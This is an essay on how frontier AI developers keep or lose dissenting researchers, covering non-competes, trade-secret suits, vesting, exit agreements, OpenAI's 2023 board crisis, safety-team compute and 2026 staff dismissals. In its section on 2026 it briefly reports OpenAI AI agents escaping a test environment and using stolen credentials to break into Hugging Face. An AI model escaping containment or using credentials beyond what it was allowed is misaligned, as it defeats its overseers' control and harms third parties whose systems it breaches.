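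California does not enforce most non-competes. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind", with a few exceptions. One covers people who sell a business, so a leader that buys a start-up can stop its founders from competing for a while.

In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, issued a rule that would have banned new non-competes nationwide from 4 September and cancelled most existing ones, except those of senior executives. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside about two weeks before that date, holding that the FTC had exceeded its powers. In September 2025 the FTC dropped its appeals and turned to pursuing individual employers, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Rule Abandoned* (2025). The FTC's *Revision of the Negative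 Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026) formally removed the ban on 12 February 2026.

State law therefore still decides whether a non-compete is enforceable, and most states enforce those that their courts consider reasonable. The federal ban would have changed little for OpenAI and Anthropic in California. Without the ban, a developer that hired its researchers in Texas or Florida could try to use non-competes to keep them.

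British courts also enforce reasonable non-competes. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that London-based Google DeepMind often uses six-month clauses for staff working on its Gemini models and year-long ones for some senior researchers. Some of these employees spend the time on "garden leave", with full pay but no work. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* quotes a former employee who called a year "forever in AI". Recent leads have lasted only two or three months, so a researcher who waits a year may return with knowledge that is several models old.

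The clauses have not stopped DeepMind's staff from founding companies. Six of the fourteen spinoffs compared earlier had founders from DeepMind, although several of those founders worked outside Britain.

### What happened when Michigan allowed non-competes

Michigan banned non-competes from 1905 until March 1985, when its legislature seems to have lifted the ban by accident while replacing its old competition laws, one of which contained it. Officials wrote more than twenty pages of analysis without mentioning non-competes, but lawyers soon noticed the change and told their clients. Since employers had apparently not asked for the new law and inventors had not expected it, researchers could treat it almost as an experiment.

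Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had worked in Michigan or in ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. They counted a job change whenever an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer, and compared how mobility changed in Michigan and in the other states after 1985, allowing for fluctuations in Michigan's car industry.

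Mobility in Michigan fell by 8.1% relative to the other states, according to Marx and Fleming's later summary, so an employer that would have lost 100 inventors lost about 92. Job changes in Michigan still increased, but by less than elsewhere. The 2008 draft had estimated a fall of 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method.

The effect was stronger for inventors with highly specialised skills, who were twice as likely to stay with their employers after the change. Frontier AI researchers are probably closer to this group than to the average inventor, because most companies that need someone to train a very large model compete with their current employer.

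Non-competes can restrain employees even when no employer sues. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition, a branch of AI. Of those who had signed a non-compete and later changed jobs, a quarter had left the field, often for lower pay. None of those who left had been to court; they acted on what they thought might happen. In a separate survey of engineers, barely three in ten of those with a non-compete had learned of it with their job offer, and most had to sign after they had turned down other employers.

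A more recent experiment found a larger effect on mobility. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2024) randomly varied the terms of about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. Removing a non-compete increased moves between competing employers by 30% to 57%, with no sign that more information leaked. That casts some doubt on the usual defence of non-competes, that they protect secrets. But an AI researcher knows far more that a competitor would want than a freelance recruiter on a short contract does.

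### Whether non-competes prevent new companies

These studies mostly count people who changed jobs, and the evidence on new companies is mixed. In *Born Different*, Baslandze and Vardishvili (2025) identified 18,012 American companies whose first patents named an inventor from an existing company. Employers in states with stricter enforcement produced fewer of these spinoffs, with the odds of a spinoff about 4% lower for each additional point on a standard index of strictness.

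The economist Gerald Carlino also studied Michigan's change in the law, but found no effect on the rate at which new firms started, according to Today's General Counsel's *Enforcing Noncompetes Creates Startup Jobs, Study Concludes* (2023). Both findings could be right, because most new firms are not spinoffs from a competitor and a fall in spinoffs might barely change the total.

In *Enforcing Covenants Not to Compete*, Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara (2014) studied how non-competes affect which spinoffs form and survive. No state enforces non-competes between law firms and their lawyers, so they used law firms as part of the comparison group for other industries. They found that states with stricter enforcement had fewer spinoffs within an industry, but those spinoffs were larger and more likely to survive. Non-competes therefore seem to discourage mostly weak founders, who posed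 little threat to a frontier leader anyway.

Founders with money behind them can wait out a non-compete or pay to end it. Marx and Fleming describe a Microsoft executive, Vic Gundotra, who spent a year out of work before joining Google. The telecoms company Nortel paid Motorola $11 million to release an executive it wanted as CEO. AI developers have offered individual researchers far more, in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

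A leader also cannot bind people who have never worked for it. *Employee spinouts along the value chain* (Adams, Bahoo-Torodi and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,175 AI start-ups from 1980 to 2014. Only 10% were spinoffs from other AI companies, while 52% had founders from industries that supplied AI companies or bought from them. The share from AI companies is probably higher now, because there were few such companies to leave in those years.

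### Agreements not to recruit colleagues

A non-solicitation clause lets people compete but bars them from recruiting their former colleagues for a time. It could hurt a breakaway developer badly, because training a frontier model takes a team, and the quickest way to assemble one is to hire people who have already worked together. OpenAI applied a version of this to Anthropic's founders, limiting their recruiting for one year.

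A clause that bars leavers from recruiting former colleagues mainly stops them from making the first approach. Colleagues can still apply on their own, and a start-up with famous founders hardly needs to contact them. California courts have also become less willing to enforce these clauses against ordinary employees since an appeal court voided one in 2018. A leader may do better to negotiate when people leave, as OpenAI did, because they have more reason to keep an agreement that also gave them something.

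### Trade-secret lawsuits

People who leave a developer can lawfully use their general skills, but not its trade secrets. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect, such as source code or the exact method for training a model. An owner who proves that a rival misused a trade secret can win damages and a court order to stop the misuse.

xAI's case against OpenAI shows how difficult that proof can be. In September 2025 xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI revise it. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, and to no misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

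The revised case focused on one engineer, Xuechen Li. Lin dismissed it in June and did not let xAI try again. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential about xAI's chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarised the ruling as finding that asking new recruits about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal. xAI appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), so a federal appeals court could still revive the case.

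Even if xAI wins its appeal, it will have to prove that OpenAI used its secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls proving use one of the hardest questions in such cases. A finished model doesn't show which training methods went into it, so the evidence is in the rival's internal records. Courts normally order the rival to hand those over only after the case survives a motion to dismiss. An analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' articles, adds that courts will not assume a company used a secret just because it hired people who knew it.

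A breakaway developer is more exposed to a lawsuit than OpenAI was. Lin distinguished the conduct of xAI's former employees from OpenAI's own, but that distinction largely disappears when the former employees own and run the new company. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, downloaded about 14,000 files before he left in 2016 and founded Otto, which Uber soon bought. Waymo, which had taken over Google's project, sued Uber and settled for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret.

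Founders can avoid most of the risk of a trade-secret lawsuit by taking no files. Anthropic's founders had OpenAI's permission for the documents they took, and OpenAI had already published much of what the founders knew about training GPT-3. Frontier developers publish less now, so more of what a researcher remembers may count as secret. But a lawsuit can take years, and by then a fast-moving rival may no longer need the disputed method.

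### Pay that leavers forfeit

AI developers pay researchers partly in shares that vest, or become the researcher's property in stages, often over four years. Researchers who leave early forfeit their unvested shares. If a researcher receives $40 million of shares that vest evenly over four years and resigns after one, they lose $30 million. Unlike a non-compete, vesting is as effective in California as elsewhere.

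The prospect of losing unvested shares has less effect on the people most likely to found a serious rival. An investor or another developer can compensate them for the loss, and they may expect to gain far more from their own company, as Anthropic's founders did. Researchers with scarce skills can also negotiate their vesting schedules, and Curi lists favourable vesting terms among the perks they now receive. Once staff can sell their vested shares, the money makes it easier for them to leave. Anthropic's public listing could therefore make some of its own staff rich enough to start competitors.

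Money also matters less to people who leave on principle. The strongest evidence is what happened when OpenAI threatened to take away shares its staff had already earned.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to agree never to criticise it and to keep the agreement secret. Those who refused risked losing all their vested equity, which for some was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

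Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and bore his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity. It also released former staff from their promises not to criticise it, except where both sides had made that promise. The exception may have covered Anthropic's founders, whose agreement was mutual.

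These agreements limited what other people could learn from a departure, but did not forbid anyone to compete. An agreement like OpenAI's leaves colleagues, investors and regulators guessing why somebody left, and can make a developer look more united than it is. Such agreements may also have kept some unhappy people from leaving, since they knew they would have to choose between their savings and their freedom to speak.

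### A project run by the state

A government can stop departing staff from founding rivals in ways that an employer can't. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment anyone created it, and made it a crime to pass that information on without permission. If a government ran a frontier AI project under similar rules, a researcher who resigned could not lawfully use what he had learned there or explain it to an investor. He might be unable to start a rival even with willing backers and plenty of chips to rent.

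The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept strict secrecy even before that law. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. When he learned late that year that Germany had given up, he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of planning to help the Soviet Union, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He went back to Britain, turned to medical physics and later shared the Nobel Peace Prize for his campaign against nuclear weapons.

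Rotblat founded no rival, but that is weak evidence that secrecy prevents rivals, because he had stopped wanting to build the bomb and no private person could have paid for the plants that made its uranium and plutonium. His case is better evidence of how a closed project can silence dissent, since his colleagues could not respond to an objection he wasn't allowed to explain.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the same British team, stayed and passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists tested a close copy in August 1949, probably a year or two sooner than they could have without spies. Fuchs was a committed communist who had begun spying in 1941, before he reached Los Alamos, so the lack of an exit does not explain his spying. Theodore Hall, a younger physicist there who also passed on secrets, was closer to a dissenter. He later said he had feared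 an American monopoly on the bomb.

A leak could help an AI rival more quickly than it helped the Soviet Union, which still had to build reactors and produce plutonium after it received the bomb plans. A rival that stole a finished model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it as soon as it had enough suitable chips. Stopping staff from leaving to found rivals may therefore replace the risk of a breakaway company, which would take years to catch up, with a smaller risk of a theft that closes the gap at once.

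It would also be hard now to stop staff from leaving to found rivals. Many people outside any government project, including researchers at Chinese companies, already know how to train large models. Some researchers at American developers are foreign citizens who could go home before the rules took effect. A state-run project could protect its later discoveries, but not what its staff and their former colleagues already knew.

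### What the leader loses by closing the exit

Restrictions on leaving can put people off joining. Marx and Fleming report that after Michigan began to enforce non-competes, more of its inventors moved to states that did not, and the most productive were especially likely to go. Some Michigan employers also became less keen on the clauses. A lawyer told Marx and colleagues that these employers had valued non-competes as a "hiring shield", then realised they had lost a "hiring sword" because their competitors' staff couldn't leave either.

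Google DeepMind may have a similar problem. Fortune (2026) reported in August that, according to an analysis by Zeki Data, which tracks technical talent, DeepMind was losing ground to OpenAI and Anthropic in the competition for researchers. Current and former staff told Fortune that the laboratory's changing identity had weakened its appeal, so non-competes are at most one cause of the decline, but they have not been enough to protect DeepMind's position.

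Staff who can't leave also have less bargaining power. Marx and Fleming cite a study by the economist Mark Garmaise that found executives changed jobs less often and earned less in states with stricter enforcement of noncompete agreements. Researchers who couldn't threaten to resign would probably lose influence over decisions too. In July 1945 about 70 Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard that urged restraint in using the atomic bomb. The petition did not reach President Truman before the bomb was used. He might have ignored it anyway, but the scientists had no competing project to join and little leverage over him.

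Non-competes could also make a leader less inventive. Garmaise found that public companies spent less on research where the law enforced them. He suggested that employees who can't take their skills elsewhere have less reason to improve them. If this applies to AI, a leader could keep more of its staff and still lose part of its lead.

Klepper and Thompson argue that blocking spinoffs also hurts other companies. When a spinoff succeeds with an idea that its parent turned down, other companies, including the parent, can copy it. They therefore suggest that it might be wise to restrict non-competes and the use of trade-secret law against spinoffs. The suggestion is tentative, because they didn't build their model to settle policy questions and it doesn't include imitation.

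Baslandze and Vardishvili weighed this benefit against the harm to the parent. Companies that lost an inventor to a new spinoff had a rate of innovation about 8% lower in the following year than companies that lost one to an existing firm, and they took until the fifth year to recover. In their model of the American economy, annual growth would be 0.22 percentage points higher if spinoffs did not harm their parents in this way, but 0.33 points lower if there were no spinoffs. Ending non-competes would raise growth by 0.10 points.

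Supporters of a single cautious leader could accept these figures and still want to stop staff from leaving to found rivals, because they think AI is already advancing too fast and could see slower innovation as a benefit. But the same restrictions would also hold back an employee with a better safety method that the leader had rejected. The restrictions are therefore most dangerous when the dissenters are right about risk and the leader is wrong.

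## Whether giving dissenters a say keeps them

A leader that can't stop its staff from leaving can try to keep them by giving them more say. Klepper and Thompson's model predicts that managers with more influence are less likely to leave. Evidence from ordinary workplaces is mixed. Richard Freeman found in *The Exit-Voice Tradeoff in the Labor Market* (1980) that American workers with a union quit less often than similar workers without one, even after accounting for union pay. But Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021), in *Voice at Work*, studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave staff at larger companies a right to representatives on boards or advisory councils, and found no effect on how many people chose to leave. The Finnish representatives mostly passed on information and gained little power, whereas a union can call a strike. Giving staff a say may keep few of them if it doesn't change what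 the company does.

### The staff who brought Altman back

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. A non-profit controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. Their power to remove the chief executive was a much stronger check than the release veto Amodei had sought in 2020.

The attempt to remove Altman failed within five days. Greg Brockman resigned at once, and several senior researchers followed. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to set up a laboratory under Altman and Brockman and to hire anyone from OpenAI at the same pay. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might go there unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Late on 21 November OpenAI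 announced that Altman would return under a new board that included only one of the directors who had removed him.

Hirschman thought a threat to leave works when people believe it. The OpenAI employees' threat was easy to believe because Microsoft had removed almost every obstacle to leaving. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology and ran the computers that trained its models, so a group that moved there could have been back at the frontier in months. The directors had to choose between reinstating Altman and overseeing a company with hardly any staff.

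The staff's reasons for wanting him back had little to do with whether OpenAI was being careful enough. Many trusted him, and the board had told them very little about why it dismissed him. Investors were also about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. Giving staff more influence makes a company more cautious only if the staff with the most leverage want caution. Even a safety team with a veto might have to give way if it blocked an important product and most of the staff were ready to follow the chief executive elsewhere.

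The crisis is an imperfect test of caution against speed, though. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and, according to OpenAI's summary, found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If the board had published its evidence on the first day, fewer people might have signed.

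During the crisis the board also tried to bring back the people OpenAI had lost in 2020. The Information reported that the board approached Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. The proposal did not get far, and Sutskever later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had been very unhappy about it and that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles.

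The merger would have given Amodei far more than he asked for in 2020 and removed a rival, but it would probably have created a stronger one. A merger can only combine two developers if their people accept it, and most of OpenAI's staff were prepared to join Altman at Microsoft, which had more money and chips than Anthropic.

Altman's return satisfied more than 700 people and kept most of the staff, but it did not keep his leading internal critics. Sutskever and Mira Murati, two of the few who could raise billions of dollars, both left in 2024 and founded rivals. Sutskever testified that Murati had supplied much of his evidence against Altman. She gave a different reason for leaving, though, so her departure may have had little to do with the crisis.

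### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI had made a different kind of concession in July 2023, four months before the crisis. It announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over those four years.

When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that its research was getting harder to do. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never came close to receiving 20% and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Altman replied publicly that OpenAI had a lot more to do on safety and was committed to doing it.

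The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce. OpenAI did not say how much computing power the team should get in any one year, so managers could refuse a request without clearly breaking their word. The promise also covered a share of what OpenAI had in July 2023 and excluded anything it bought later. If OpenAI had 100 units then and its total tripled every year, the team's 20 units would fall from a fifth of the total to less than 1% in three years.

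After Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over the alignment work, followed him there in August 2024 and later moved to Thinking Machines. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed from the team in April 2024, started an investment fund. Of the four, only Sutskever founded a competing developer, but Leike and Schulman strengthened existing rivals.

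Accommodation seems to have failed here because the company didn't deliver it. But the chips may not have been enough to keep Leike, who also wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. Schulman, by contrast, said when he left that the leadership was committed to alignment research and that he wanted to concentrate on technical work. He may have been being polite, but his statement is a reason not to treat every departure from a safety team as a protest.

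### Whether the 2020 departures had already weakened caution

If Amodei and his colleagues had stayed, OpenAI might have dealt with its later disputes differently. One reason is Hirschman's point that the people who care most about a problem tend to leave first. In 2020 Amodei's group could hold up a contract or block a customer, while Leike's team in 2024 had to ask for chips. Amodei ran research, so the company needed his cooperation for its main product. Sutskever seems to be the only person with his concerns who was in that position afterwards.

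Other evidence suggests that OpenAI recovered. Leike joined from DeepMind in early 2021, weeks after Amodei's group resigned, and helped develop the training that made GPT-3 follow instructions. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it. Both are signs that the company still had some interest in caution, although the training also made the models much easier to sell.

The departures would have had little direct effect on the 2023 staff letter. If fifteen more people had worked at OpenAI and all had refused to sign, about nine in ten of the staff would still have signed. An indirect effect could have been much larger, because senior researchers choose whom to hire, and many cautious applicants went to Anthropic once it existed.

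OpenAI's unpublished internal records could show whether caution declined. The useful records would list launches from 2019 to 2023, who objected to each, why, and whether the objection delayed it. If objections became rarer or less effective after December 2020 while the models grew more dangerous, that would support the theory. The same records from DeepMind, also unpublished, would help separate the effect of the departures from that of the commercial pressure on every developer, because DeepMind lost no comparable group that winter.

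### What researchers won in 2026

By 2026 researchers were publicly pressing their employers. In July a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Afterwards more than 1,000 people at frontier developers signed an open letter calling for "pacing", or slowing development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, puts the number at more than 1,300.

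Several decisions then matched what the researchers wanted. Curi reports that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Altman said in September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives now have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep the best researchers.

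Some government officials complained to Curi that AI companies oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another. A source close to the administration said OpenAI's researchers had "neutered" the company, though a White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner. Researchers at Anthropic also complicated its attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Any agreement these companies make with the government or each other now also has to be acceptable to their leading scientists.

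### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. It said they had mishandled sensitive information. All three had openly criticised the industry or OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes a post from 11 September in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that it let him say so.

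Their accounts of the dismissals differ from the company's, and partly from each other's:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said a manager told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing.
- Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He was working with other companies on ways to keep AI models easy to monitor, and the three wrote that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
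- Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she said, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.

OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. In OpenAI's favour, many other employees criticised it that summer and kept their jobs. But Aschenbrenner told a similar story in 2024, saying OpenAI had dismissed him for sharing a safety document with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, which OpenAI regarded as a leak.

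The dismissals could discourage others from speaking even if OpenAI had good grounds. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three published a letter on 8 October warning that sudden dismissals were "chilling the open culture" of the company. They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. A research leader replied in an internal memo that the company strongly agrees with these recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns. But employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke can't be sure they are following it themselves. Their safest course is to say less to people like METR's investigators, who depend on frank conversations with staff.

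### Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still owned some in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would lead it to do so.

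Two senior colleagues endorsed much of this in public and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and that the company had no plan clearly on track to prevent it. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on model oversight, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. He thought companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

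Hubinger and Marks may have stayed partly because they work on making AI safer. They can believe that AI is very dangerous and still think their own work reduces the danger. Coxon's work made models more capable, which is harder to justify for someone who thinks models are improving too fast. Money could also have played a part, since Anthropic was about to go public. If jobs and shares explain most of the difference, Anthropic's tolerance of open criticism deserves less credit for keeping people.

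Amodei also told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. In *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post from that week, paddo (2026) argues that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing, because Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban on improving models and Amodei wanted to keep building at a controlled pace. Anthropic has since delayed a training run and paused the general release of new advanced models, so it has given up something, though much less than a ban would require.

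Coxon's resignation probably owed its impact to the people who stayed. His first post had 169 million views within five days, against 6 million for Leike's in 2024, and paddo thinks the difference was that insiders confirmed what he wrote. Politicians responded quickly, and Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Hirschman mostly treated exit and voice as alternatives, but here they reinforced each other, because Coxon could speak without worrying about his job and his former colleagues were senior enough to make his claims believable.

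There is no public sign that Coxon, Korbak, Balesni or Wang has founded a rival. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon was thinking of writing independent commentary or working for an auditor. All four left between early September and the start of October 2026, and new companies often keep quiet at first, so this could change. Amodei's group believed in 2020 that a careful company should build frontier models. Dissenters who instead think the race itself is the problem and want everyone to slow down are less likely to become competitors, however badly their employer treats them.

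### What each form of accommodation costs

A developer can accommodate dissenters by giving them a veto, a reserved share of resources, a protected way to raise concerns, or a separate unit with its own leadership. The ratings below are rough judgements, since no developer has tried all four.

| Form | Cost in speed | Cost in secrecy | Cost in unity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto over releases | High when someone uses it | Low if the holder is an insider | High, because two authorities can deadlock |
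| Reserved computing power | About two months for a fifth of the chips | Low | Moderate, because other teams want the chips |
| Protected channel for concerns | Low | High if concerns reach outsiders | Moderate, because disputes may become public |
| Separate unit | Moderate, because teams duplicate work | Low | High, because the unit could leave as a group |

A veto gives dissenters the most power, but how much the developer gives up depends on who holds it. In September 2024 OpenAI gave a board committee led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter authority to delay a launch until the committee was satisfied about safety. This resembles the veto Amodei wanted, but it is less useful for keeping researchers because directors hold it. A release veto also covers less of what worries people now, because many of the staff who spoke out in 2026 objected to how companies train models and use them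 internally, which a developer could keep doing without releasing anything.

The delay from reserving computing power for safety research is easier to estimate. If a developer's computing power grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI found Anthropic's spending did, giving up a fifth of it delays the main research programme by about two months. The delay stays the same as long as that growth continues, but recent leads have lasted only two or three months. The actual delay may be shorter, because safety research sometimes improves products, as training models to follow instructions did.

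In return, the developer makes leaving less attractive. A fifth of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026 would be $10 billion a year, more than Safe Superintelligence has raised in total. A safety researcher with a secure claim on that much computing would have to give up a great deal to start a company. OpenAI's 2023 promise did not provide a secure claim. A better promise would state a share of each year's computing spending and let someone outside management check that the developer provides it.

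Protected channels are easy for a company to offer because they let staff raise concerns without giving them power over decisions. In June 2024 a group of current and former staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for an anonymous way to take concerns to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel and protects certain employees who report serious dangers to their managers or to the government. As passed, it did not give the same protection to conversations with an outside evaluator like METR, the kind of contact at issue in OpenAI's dismissals.

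Letting employees talk to an evaluator puts a frontier developer's secrets at risk. Its methods are worth billions of dollars, and an employee who decides alone what is safe to share may be wrong. The company could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance with the evaluator which subjects employees may discuss, and by having someone other than their managers judge any alleged breach.

A separate unit lets dissenters run their own work by their own rules. The nearest example is Google's DeepMind. Its leaders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing, according to a Wall Street Journal report. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's three founders, stayed anyway, and Hassabis later took charge of Google's combined AI laboratory. The third,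 Mustafa Suleyman, had already moved to another job at Google and left in 2022 to found Inflection.

Google refused to give DeepMind its own management and legal identity, and still kept the two founders who mattered most to its research. They may have stayed because Google could supply computing power that no investor would then have matched, or because Hassabis gained influence in other ways. If Google had agreed, DeepMind would have had most of what it needed to leave.

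### Shared power and a single will

The argument for a single leader depends on a developer that can decide to slow down and then do it. Sharing power with dissenters may leave the developer unable to decide, but refusing to share it may drive away the people who put it ahead. When leaving is easy enough, no division of influence can keep both sides, and the leader could give up some control in a compromise and still lose people.

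In 2026 sharing power seems to have made OpenAI somewhat less consistent without removing its ability to slow down. Both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training that summer while they investigated what their models had done, which Nolan attributes partly to pressure from staff. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that Anthropic said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict. A developer with a fully unified leadership might have kept going. People who want one developer in the lead because it could then take more care therefore have less reason to object to a divided company than people who want that developer to win quickly.

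Staff influence could make a promise to slow down more believable. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) that negotiators who need approval at home can make fewer agreements, but can bargain harder because the other side knows their limits. OpenAI's researchers are a little like a parliament. They would probably approve a joint slowdown of the kind that over 1,000 people had requested, but would be less likely to approve a military contract. A rival could expect many of them to protest or resign if OpenAI broke the slowdown agreement.

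This assumes that the influential staff want caution. The same company's staff used their leverage in 2023 to restore a chief executive the board no longer trusted, and their interests could shift again. An employee with $20 million in shares loses money if a long pause lowers the share price. New hires may also be less worried than the people they replace, particularly if worried people keep resigning.

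OpenAI's refusals to share power have affected its lead to very different degrees. The group that left in 2020 had led its main research and went on to build a rival of equal strength. The departures of 2024 have not produced a comparable rival so far, and the three people OpenAI dismissed in 2026 were not building its most capable models. A chief executive who looked only at the lead could reasonably conclude that overruling safety staff does little damage to it as long as the people who train the models don't leave with them. But Coxon trained models, and many of those who signed the July letter do too.
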